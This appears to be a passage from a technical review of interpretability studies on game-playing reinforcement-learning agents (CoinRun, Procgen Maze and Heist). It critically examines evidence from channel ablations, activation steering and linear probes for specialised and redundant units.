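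Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small configuration of coloured pixels because nothing else in the game has the same configuration. Optimisation searches all possible images, the vast majority of which the game never produces, and on those images a detector that uses this shortcut can respond to almost anything. Using real frames limits the search to images on which the detector works.

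Networks trained to predict CoinRun's rewards show the same problem. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained such networks on pairs of successive frames. The correct reward is 10 when the player reaches the coin and zero otherwise. Images that Filan optimised to raise the predicted reward looked like noise with pink regions that turned cyan, and the network predicted rewards between 200 and 1,200 for them. Another network predicted an average reward of 40 for pairs of unrelated random-pixel images. Although Filan optimised the networks' outputs rather than their hidden units, and these networks don't choose actions, the result fits the explanation that the networks behave sensibly only on images like those in the game.

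### Removing a detector

To test two of the detectors, Hilton and colleagues changed the network's weights by hand. They wanted the next layer to receive everything in 2b except the part along a chosen direction v. The matrix that removes this part is

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. They multiplied the next layer's filter weights by P at each of the filter's 25 positions. If v is exactly one-hot, the edit simply sets all the weights that read one channel to zero. There are 800 of them, 25 for each of the 32 channels in the next layer. The real directions were close to one-hot, so the edits come close to ablating a single channel.

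The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object that caused them. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
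| Without the left-moving-enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the direction that responds to buzzsaws increased the number of levels failed because of buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276 and had no measurable effect on other failures. This selective effect is much better evidence of specialisation than patches or attributions.

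Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the agent's failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.39, or 39 per cent as much. By this measure, the edited agent kept about three fifths of its ability to avoid buzzsaws. The team did not retrain the network after the edit, so whatever supported the remaining ability was already present before it.

The team built the network without connections that skip layers, so all the agent's information about the image has to pass through layer 2b. The edit blocked only one direction in that layer, so the remaining information about buzzsaws must have passed through the rest of it. Other buzzsaw detectors, such as the "buzzsaw or platform" direction, could have carried it, or it could have passed through as edges and colours from which later layers could detect a buzzsaw.

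Repeating the edit on more directions brought the loss to about 50 per cent by the same measure. The team could not go much further without harming the agent's other abilities, which suggests that some of the remaining information was in channels that also serve other purposes. Removing one channel would have been a poor way to estimate how much of the layer deals with buzzsaws.

These other sources are backups in that they preserve part of the function. The edits don't show whether they also contribute when the main detector is intact. Removing only the other sources would help to answer this. If failures stayed near 0.37 per cent, the other sources would matter only when the main detector was gone. The figure of three fifths doesn't measure the share of units involved, because even a weak remaining signal of a buzzsaw could tip the choice of action towards jumping and so prevent many failures.

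The enemy edit was less selective. Failures from enemies moving left rose about 29-fold, but failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 12 levels to 97. Enemies can change direction, so one that escaped detection while moving left might have turned before the collision. The detector may also contribute a little to detecting enemies that move right. A test with enemies that never turn would distinguish these explanations. No test used invisible enemies, so the size of any backup for this detector is unknown.

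### The coin detector and the agent's behaviour

The coin detector's role in behaviour is much less certain. In normal levels, coins increase the value estimate. But when the coin is placed at random in the level, the same agent usually ignores it and runs to the right-hand end. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game that also lacked the speed squares, but the agent still dodged obstacles competently.

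During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end and running to the coin earned the same reward. Training also left open how much the coin and the scenery around it should each contribute to the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues give the example of an estimate that should rise by 2 per cent when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the long wall beside it, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both give the same estimate on nearly every training frame, which may be why some attributions have an unexpected sign, such as positive contributions from a buzzsaw channel.

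The agent also doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions. The value and policy outputs share the layers below them, but a detector can influence one far more than the other. The coin channel responds to coins and contributes to the value estimate, but there is no evidence that it makes the agent go to a coin. The buzzsaw channel fits the definition of a specialised unit used here much better.

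### Why the detectors were in the third layer

The team found the other layers much harder to interpret. Earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour patterns, which were enough to recognise the game's few graphics. Later layers seemed to contain mixtures of several objects with no simple label.

The network's design also affected how concentrated the object detectors were in one layer. The team modified the IMPALA network to make it easier to interpret, without a noticeable loss of performance. The change that seemed to help most was using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. With 12, the object detectors were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. So even on the same task, the number of specialised units in a single layer depends partly on how many layers the network has.

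### The diversity hypothesis

The team noticed that the third layer deals with the positions of objects, which CoinRun randomises. The graphics and rules vary little, and the layers that would deal with them were hard to interpret. This led to the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and usually not otherwise.

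Hilton and colleagues reason that a network trained on a few levels can memorise them, using any detail that distinguishes one moment from another. A network trained on many levels needs features that also work on other levels, and such features are more likely to match things that people have names for. They do not expect level diversity to be enough on its own, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

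They tested this with agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers independently scored eight features per agent, without knowing how many levels the agent had trained on. They judged how consistently a feature picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the two agents' average success on new levels and the average of the four sets of scores.

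| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their own training levels, so their training results did not reveal the difference. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the general point that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data yet compute their answers in different ways, and then generalise differently. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

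The trend is large, but the scores are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 per cent interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because an agent that has memorised its levels has a smoother value estimate. They stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate it. The team calls the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

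Another weakness of the scoring rule is that it builds in some link between interpretability and success on new levels. It penalises a feature if background objects influence the value estimate, and agents memorise levels by relying on the background. The scores also don't measure specialisation directly. A channel that responded only to one cloud in level 37 would be extremely selective but would still count as uninterpretable.

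The failure of the optimised images also complicates the hypothesis. If a lack of visual variety caused it, randomly generated graphics should have helped, but they didn't. The team suggests that diversity may matter relative to what the task requires. New graphics don't force a network to learn richer visual features if a few pixels are still enough to tell the objects apart.

### Evidence since 2020

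A direct test would vary the number of levels, hide that number completely from the people who score the features, and check the features by ablation. The relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 each do only some of these things.

*Stack more levels* (2026) supports the claim that diversity improves generalisation. It trained agents on between 100 and 50,000 levels of a Mario game and tested them on 1,000 others. An agent rewarded for running won 9.1 per cent of the new levels after training on 100, and 64.8 per cent after training on 50,000. An agent that collected coins improved from 20.2 to 85.5 per cent. An agent that fought enemies did best with 10,000 levels, at 82.3 per cent, and fell to 68.0 per cent with 50,000. This may be because all the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each. The results concern the agents' play rather than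 their units, and a test of interpretability would have to account for this difference in practice.

*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) comes closer to linking a network's internals to its success on new levels, because it uses the weights of trained agents to predict how well they generalise. Each CoinRun agent trained on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and then played 500 new ones. Because every agent trained on the same number of levels, the study can't show the effect of level diversity. Weights can also predict success without containing any feature that a person could name.

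In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five kinds of agent on only 10 CoinRun levels for 1 million steps. One kind received extra reward for reaching states it could not predict, and its attention maps increasingly picked out platform edges and collectable objects. This seems to contradict the idea that interpretable features need thousands of levels, but the maps describe whole networks, and a map can highlight a platform edge because the agent has memorised that particular edge. Pandev also did not vary the number of levels.

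Atari games pose a similar challenge, because their levels are not generated afresh for each episode. The Seaquest agent still had a channel that tracked the submarine. *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find some interpretable features in a Ms. Pac-Man agent, though fewer than work on language models had suggested. Interpretable features can therefore form without generated levels. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the submarine and the ghosts move around the screen and appear in many positions during ordinary play. The relevant diversity may come from how objects move as much as from the number of levels.

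In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that met a new map in every episode of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one or two items in the observation and recorded how the value estimate changed, rather than attributing the estimate to activations. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6 per cent of the test cases, the estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe than with either one alone or neither. This shows directly that the estimate depends on the combination, which attribution can only suggest. It does not identify the units responsible, and every agent had diverse maps, so the results cannot be compared with those of an agent that had less diverse ones.

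Training on generated levels does not guarantee that a network learns the features one might expect, as Filan's reward networks show. They were trained on data from 9,925 episodes of CoinRun and predicted rewards accurately on ordinary frames. Filan then edited 16 pairs of frames in which the player reached the coin. The correct reward was always 10, but one network's average prediction fell from 9.7 for the originals to 6.0 when the coin and the player's character were further left, and to 0.15 when the character jumped up to a coin above it. Linear probes also recovered the distance between the character and the coin poorly. Even on frames with a visible coin, a probe on this network's best layer still had about half the squared error of always guessing the average.

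Filan points out that the probes might have missed an unusual encoding of distance, but the edited frames show that the networks did not use distance properly. Whether this counts against the diversity hypothesis depends on the meaning of "level of abstraction". CoinRun varies the route to the coin but always puts the coin at the end, so the training data had little diversity in the relation that Filan changed. If that relation is at the relevant level of abstraction, the hypothesis predicts the failure. But nobody has defined the levels in advance, and without a definition almost any missing feature could be attributed to too little diversity at the right level.

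## Procgen Maze: eleven channels that track the same goal

The CoinRun agent could still partly avoid buzzsaws after its buzzsaw detector was edited out, so other channels in the layer must have carried some of the same information. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) identified such channels directly in a maze-running agent. They found eleven channels in one layer that all track the position of a piece of cheese, the agent's goal, and they call the network's representation of this goal redundant. Their experiments give good evidence that the channels influence where the agent goes, but much less evidence that it could do without any one of them.

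### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Procgen Maze comes from the same collection of generated games as CoinRun. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, and the mouse moves in one of four directions or stays put. The network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million weights and no memory.

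Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that competently pursue a goal their designers did not intend. They trained each network on 100,000 mazes and varied the size of the top-right area where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right five by five squares. When the cheese is somewhere else, this agent sometimes fetches it and sometimes runs to the corner instead.

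The agent has to choose at the decision square, the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top-right corner. In 5,239 mazes with such a fork and with the cheese outside the training area, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was near the top-right corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line. The agent can't walk through walls, so the effect of straight-line distance suggests that it responds partly to how near the cheese looks.

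### How the team picked out the channels

The eleven channels are in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The network has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, but none bypasses this layer. Any information about the cheese that reaches later layers must therefore pass through these 128 channels.

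Grietzer found the first one, channel 55, while looking through the channels that changed when the cheese was present. Its activations are positive (around 0.6) where the cheese is and mostly negative (around −0.2) elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They then looked through all 128 channels and judged by eye that eleven tracked the cheese this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

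No score or threshold separates these eleven channels from the other 117, so another observer might have chosen a different set. People also notice a bright moving patch more easily than a faint change across a whole grid. The eleven are therefore only the conspicuous cheese trackers, and many more channels could contain some information about the cheese.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

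Mini and colleagues used resampling to test whether the eleven channels affect behaviour. They replaced these channels' activations with those from a second maze, the donor, left the other 117 channels alone, and checked whether the most likely action at the fork changed.

If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding where the cheese is, a donor maze with its cheese in the same place should make no difference, however different its walls are. A donor with its cheese elsewhere should mislead the agent. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the donor's cheese was elsewhere and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

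The simple account does not explain the 11 per cent, because those donors supplied the correct cheese location and something else in the eleven channels must have changed the action. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak effect through other features of the maze. Some of the changes may have occurred where two actions were almost equally likely, since a tiny disturbance is then enough to reverse the choice. In either case, only the difference between 40 and 11 per cent is evidence about cheese location.

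The channels may still have mattered in the other 60 per cent of cases. A false cheese location doesn't always require a different step, because it may lie down the same branch as the real one, or the agent may be heading for the corner regardless. The other 117 channels still come from the real maze, and some of them may encode the real cheese's location.

An appendix to the paper includes a control with eleven other channels, chosen at random. The control uses a different measure, the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The team's earlier blog post has almost the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, and adds figures for two single channels.

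| Channels replaced | Donor's cheese in the same place | Donor's cheese elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese trackers | 0.88% | 1.26% | 0.38 |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% | −0.06 |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% | 0.13 |
| Channel 52, chosen at random | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.00 |

The cheese's location alters the effect of the trackers but not that of the random channels, as the team expected. But even when the location stays the same, the trackers' effect is 0.88 per cent, more than two thirds of their effect when it changes, so on this measure most of the disturbance does not depend on where the cheese is. The team admits that the result is weaker than it should be if the channels carried only location, and suggests that looking for striking channels may have favoured those with a large influence of any kind. The average also includes long corridors,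 where there is little to decide, so it can hide a few large changes at forks.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Resampling replaces 2,816 activations at once, but Mini and colleagues also tried changing just one. They chose a target square in the maze and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55's grid to +5.5. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese.

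This is strong evidence of a causal role, because the edit adds a signal at a chosen place and the mouse goes there. The team also tried setting every value in the grid to −0.2 except at the target, and the mouse changed course just as before, so the detailed pattern of negative values seems to matter little.

However, +5.5 is about nine times the channel's usual response to cheese, which is 0.6. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026), a study of an agent whose targets share channels, warns that such extreme values may exploit the network's weights without showing how the network normally works. The edit shows that later layers can use channel 55 to steer the mouse, but not how much they rely on it at its usual value.

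To compare edits, the paper uses a score for the direct path from the start to a target. If the path has t steps and the agent takes the right action at each with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. It allows comparison between long and short paths, but it is not a success rate. If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its score is 0.42, but the mouse follows it without a mistake only 7 per cent of the time.

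The team removed the cheese from the mazes and aimed the edits at every square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with an edit to channel 55 alone and 0.695 with an edit to all eleven channels. The score describes a typical single step, so the difference compounds over a path. A score of 0.647 means about a 1 in 6,000 chance of walking a 20-step path perfectly, and 0.695 means about 1 in 1,450.

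It's still hard to say how much the ten extra channels contribute. The edits used different strengths, which the team had tuned to work well: +5.5 for channel 55 alone and +1.0 for each of the eleven. The paper shows the unedited agent's score only as heatmap colours, so there is no baseline figure for judging a gain of 0.048. An intermediate edit set the seven channels the paper calls "effective" to +2.3 each. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in a web summary of the paper that this edit did better than channel 55 alone and worse than all eleven.

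None of the edits can send the mouse to every part of the maze. With the seven-channel edit, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the route to the top-right corner, but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner, so the edited signal seems to have the same limits as the real one.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that mechanisms beyond the eleven channels also track the cheese. That is plausible, since the other 117 channels could carry more information about it. But the edits are also crude, because real cheese may produce a patch of activations with a particular shape in each channel, and a single high value doesn't reproduce that. A better comparison would copy the eleven channels' activations from a run with real cheese at the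 target into a run without cheese. If the mouse then went to the target as reliably as it goes to real cheese, there would be no need to invoke other channels.

### Are the eleven channels redundant?

Mini and colleagues call the representation redundant because eleven channels track the same object. We can't tell from the count alone whether the channels are duplicates, serve as backups for each other, or differ in some way that nobody has examined.

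The evidence on whether the channels duplicate each other is mixed. All eleven have positive activations near the cheese, and raising one activation in channel 88 affects the mouse much as raising one in channel 55 does. Raising one in channel 42 has a different effect, which seems limited to certain parts of the maze. The team also reports evidence from integrated gradients that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. This difference in use doesn't rule out duplicates, because two channels with identical activations can have different outgoing weights. A direct test would correlate the eleven grids over many mazes, or check whether a weighted sum of ten of them reproduces the eleventh. Neither the paper nor the blog post includes such a test, although the recorded activations would have been enough to run one.

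The different effects of channel 42 fit better with a division of labour. In the discussion under the blog post, a team member suggests that channels 42 and 88 each start a calculation that draws the mouse to the cheese, but under slightly different conditions. For example, one might matter when the cheese is near the corner and the other when the cheese is near the mouse. In that case, removing either channel would impair the agent in some mazes, so the two would not be redundant. The team could have tested this by silencing one channel at a time and sorting the results by the cheese's position.

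The closest thing to a test for backups is an informal experiment in the blog post, in which Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This "reliably but subtly" weakened the pull of the cheese and had no other visible effect. The effect would be small if other channels compensated for the loss of channel 55, but also if the eleven channels simply added their signals together.

Removing the channels singly and in groups would distinguish these cases. The experiment would need to measure action probabilities as well as routes, because a small loss may leave the route unchanged. If removing a group causes a much larger loss than the sum of the separate losses, the channels in it compensate for each other. The paper's appendices contain no such experiment. The team raised the activations of a subset, the seven "effective" channels, but never silenced them. The blog post reports resampling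 four channels (42, 55, 77 and 88) without the other seven, but only in one maze. Action probabilities there changed by 1.0 per cent with a false cheese location and by 0.3 per cent with the true one.

In the resampling results, a false location added 0.13 percentage points to the effect of replacing channel 55 and 0.38 points to the effect of replacing all eleven channels. If the eleven had equal and independent effects, channel 55 would account for an eleventh of the total, but it accounts for about a third. Either channel 55 is much more influential than the average channel in the group, or the channels' effects overlap, so that the other ten add less once channel 55 has changed. Measuring each channel's effect separately would show which explanation is right.

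In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley (2023) silenced 16 channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network by setting them all to zero. Betley chose the channels that seemed most important for a particular maze. The action probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, which suggests that the information is spread over many channels at that depth. However, this was only one maze, and Betley warns that zero is an unnatural value for some of the channels. One of them has a total activation that ranges from about 20 to 55.

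A different maze agent also provides some indirect evidence. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained linear probes to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese on one particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese. The probes were about 99 per cent accurate on the outputs of the network's residual blocks. The team then split a probe's weights into components, each combining one mixture of channels with one spatial pattern. The largest component explained 30 per cent of the variance in the weights, and it took 16 components to explain 90 per cent.

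If the cheese signal came from a set of exact copies, a probe could read all of them with the same spatial pattern and would need only one component. The probe needed 16, which suggests that the signals are more varied. But a probe won't necessarily find the simplest solution, and it may use channels that the agent doesn't. This agent also has an unusual design, in which layers multiply the outputs of two filters, so its figures can't be applied to the eleven channels.

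The evidence thus supports redundancy in the loose sense that several channels track the location of the cheese. Whether the agent needs all of them is an open question, and a few hours of ablation on the published network could probably answer much of it.

### Changing two goals in one layer

A cruder edit to the same layer changes all 128 channels at once. With the mouse at its starting square, the team runs the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector", a list of 32,768 numbers. The team subtracts this fixed list from the layer's activations at every step the mouse takes.

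In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the layer. The vector seems to hide the cheese at one location. It often works in another maze if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the original maze, and usually fails if it is further away.

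Adding the vector has almost no effect. One explanation is saturation, as with the two coin detectors in the worked example. If the network already registers the cheese fully, a stronger signal would have no further effect.

Turner made a second vector for the top-right corner of the grid. In many mazes this corner is walled off, so the mouse can only get near it. Turner opened a path to the corner and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the paper's main text has the opposite sign, but the appendix matches Turner's description.) Adding this "top-right vector" makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Subtracting it does not make the mouse less likely to go there, and Turner doesn't know why.

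When the team combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner. The layer therefore holds information about both goals in a form that lets researchers change one without disrupting the other. The goals may still share channels, because each vector can change any of the 128, and two vectors can use the same channels in different proportions and still have separate effects. Comparing the vectors' sizes in each channel would show how much they overlap, but neither the paper nor Turner's post does so.

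How the later layers use these signals is mostly unknown, as the team says in its blog post. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a Sokoban network, makes the related criticism that this and similar work identifies the concepts a network represents but not the algorithm it has learned.

Betley's study suggests that several channels in the last convolutional layer represent directions. Channel 121, for example, is highly active when the mouse should go up. When the cheese was in the training area, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of the mazes where the channel was highly active, but it usually didn't reach the cheese.

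Betley then tested the channel in 1,000 mazes where the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, so going up was seldom useful. With channel 121 set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes, up from 40 per cent. The channel affects behaviour, but it is specialised for a direction rather than a goal, since it can lead the mouse to the cheese in one maze and to the empty corner in another.

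## Procgen Heist: shared channels for several targets

The maze agent had only one object to find, so its eleven cheese channels couldn't show whether a network gives each target its own channels or uses the same ones for all. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studies an agent with four targets. The researchers conclude that the targets share channels, and that the level of activity in those channels encodes the current target. Their interventions redirect the agent reliably, but the evidence against specialised channels is weaker than it first appears.

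### Three keys and a gem

Heist belongs to the same collection of generated games as CoinRun and Maze. The agent walks through a maze to a gem, which may be behind up to three locked doors. It needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red. Some levels have fewer keys, and in the simplest the agent can walk straight to the gem.

The network uses the five-layer design that Hilton and colleagues made for CoinRun. It was trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of new levels, because it failed to learn the game from the usual 200 to 500 fixed ones. Its average reward was 9.99 out of a possible 10. The researchers saved 60 checkpoints during training, but most of the results come from one. The general pattern of activity also appeared in other checkpoints, though the roles of particular channels changed from one checkpoint to another.

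The trained agent follows the key order even when the level doesn't require it. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, it went to the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time, although only the gem ends the level.

### Swapping the object at the end of a corridor

To find out how the network distinguishes its targets, the researchers used what they call parallel rollouts. They placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and recorded one walk. At each step they captured four versions of the image, identical except that the object at the target location was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. For each version, they averaged each channel's activations over its whole grid. This gives each channel four curves, one per object, that show how its average activation changes during the walk.

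The curves had nearly the same shape but differed in height. Correlations between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. The researchers infer that the same channels serve all four objects and that the level of activation distinguishes one object from another.

Identical paths would produce much of this correlation anyway. At every step, the four images show the same walls and the agent in the same place, so a channel that responds only to the agent's position would have a correlation of 1.

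A channel that detected only blue keys could also have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores a constant difference in level between two curves. Suppose the agent's movement makes a channel's average go through 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.18, and a blue key always adds 0.05. The curve is then 0.15, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.23 with the blue key and the original curve with any other object, so the two are perfectly correlated.

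A simple model shows what the correlations do measure. Let each curve be the sum of a part common to all four objects, with variance S over time, and a part specific to one object, with variance D. If the specific parts are independent of each other, the correlation is

r = S / (S + D)

A correlation of 0.956 then means that 4.4 per cent of the variation over time is specific to the object, and 0.931 means 6.9 per cent. These figures exclude differences in level, which the researchers think encode the object's identity.

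The response levels are better evidence. If a channel were dedicated to the blue key, its curve for that key would differ from the other three, which would coincide. The curves published for conv4a are all separate, which suggests that some channels respond to several objects by different amounts. However, these curves come from the channels that varied most between objects, which may not be typical. It would help to count how many of the layer's channels distinguish all four objects and how many distinguish only one from the rest.

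A fifth version of the walk, with no object, would provide a baseline. Subtracting its curve from the other four would isolate each object's contribution for comparison. The levels also need testing in other mazes. A channel's average depends on the layout and on how many objects remain, so a level that indicates a green key in one maze might indicate a blue key in another.

### Adding the same number to every activation

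If the level of activation encodes the target, shifting that level should change the target. To test this, the researchers added a constant to every activation in a layer and ran the agent in the cross-shaped maze, with the objects randomly assigned to the arms.

| Layer | Constant added | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | red key, 52% |
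| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12.2% |

The objects' positions varied, so a preference for one arm couldn't explain the switch from blue to green. The agent must have changed its preference between the objects, and it could still find its way. Getting it to the gem was harder. The best rate was 50 per cent, with an offset in the first layer, and offsets in conv4a never got above 3 per cent.

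The researchers propose that activations are strongly negative early in a level and rise as the agent collects things. Adding 4.8 would then imitate a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next, and larger offsets should lead the agent to the red key and then to the gem. But the red key needed a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a. The researchers are unsure why, and concede that it is hard to predict which offset will produce which target.

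There is also a simpler way to describe the edit. Suppose the next layer reads the shifted activations directly. A unit there has weights wᵢ on inputs xᵢ and a constant b, so adding c to every input gives

b + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + c) = (b + c Σ wᵢ) + Σ wᵢxᵢ

The offset therefore acts like a change to the bias of each unit in the next layer, equal to c times the sum of that unit's weights. With c = 4.8, a unit whose weights add up to 0.5 gains 2.4, and one whose weights add up to −0.5 loses 2.4. If the next layer had one unit for green keys and another for blue keys, the offset could strengthen the first and weaken the second. The switch to the green key is compatible with specialised units in later layers as well as with a code based on levels.

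### Negative regions and the channels that carry them

The researchers then looked at the grids without averaging them. In conv4a, regions of strong negative activation tracked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activation around it rose to near zero. During one episode, the average activation of channel 18 rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The researchers call this spatial gating and propose that the negative regions mark places of interest, which the network clears as the agent completes its objectives.

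To test this, they set the activations in three arms of the cross-shaped maze to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although the others were open. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this is better causal evidence than the large offsets.

It is unclear how negative activations could guide the agent. The CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* replaces negative values with zero between layers. If the Heist network did this immediately after the recorded activations, later layers would receive the same input from −12.6 as from 0, and setting a negative region to zero would have no effect. The edit worked, so either negative values reach the later layers in some form or the edited regions also contained positive values.

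Pooling might account for some of the erratic results with offsets. The CoinRun design uses L2 pooling, which squares the activations in each two-by-two block, averages them and takes the square root. If the pooling came before the step that removes negative values, a block of −12s would become +12, so a strongly negative region would produce a strong signal. An upward offset would then weaken the signal from negative activations and strengthen the signal from positive ones.

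The edit also erases more than a marker for places of interest, because setting an arm's activations to zero can remove the signals for its corridor, walls and object. An agent without that information might avoid the arm whatever code the network uses. A narrower test would replace the activations in one arm with those from the same maze with that arm empty. If the agent then ignored the arm but could still walk through it to reach something else, the edit would have removed the object's attraction and kept the information the agent needs to navigate.

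Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of zeroed arms every time. The researchers found these 13 by starting with all 32 and dropping channels from the edit one at a time, keeping a channel only if the agent sometimes entered a zeroed arm without it. Dropping one more cut the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

A channel left out of the edit stays intact, so this drop does not measure the harm done by losing a channel. That one intact channel, together with the 19 that were never in the final set, can sometimes draw the agent into an arm where the other 12 are silent. This is some evidence of backup, since part of the attraction remains after the loss of 12 channels that normally contribute to it.

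The toy layer from the worked example shows why this kind of search collects backups. Either C1 or C2 can supply the whole coin signal, so the smallest set an experimenter can silence to eliminate it contains both. A search for the smallest set that preserves the signal would keep only one of them. The 13 Heist channels may therefore include duplicates, and the network might work with far fewer.

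The other 19 channels may serve functions that this test didn't measure, or carry the same signal too weakly to attract the agent on their own. The final set of 13 can also depend on the order in which the researchers dropped channels. Silencing each of the 13 by itself, and then the 19 as a group, would show more clearly which channels the network can do without.

### Object detectors in the first layer

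The strongest evidence of specialisation comes from the first layer, conv1a, where five single channels identified blue keys with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five identified red keys and three identified the gem. The researchers regard these channels as highly specialised detectors whose signals later layers combine.

These channels may be little more than colour filters. The first layer applies its weights directly to the pixels, so a channel with positive weights on blue and negative ones on red and green would respond to blue keys, and probably to blue locks too. The accuracy is also less impressive if the task was to say whether a particular one of four equally common objects was present, because always answering "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time. Nobody silenced these channels to see whether the agent then missed blue keys but still found red ones.

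Five channels all identify blue keys. They could be duplicates, or they could respond to different edges of the key or to blue against different backgrounds. Correlating their grids over many levels would help distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers also trained two sets of linear probes on whole layers. One set identified the current target, and the other identified the direction the agent should move.

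| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 (dense) | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 (dense) | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 (dense) | 21.1% | 20.4% |

They interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers work out how to reach it. Accuracy for the target does fall in the dense layers. It is less clear that accuracy for direction rises, because it is already 63.6 per cent in conv3a and slightly lower in fc1.

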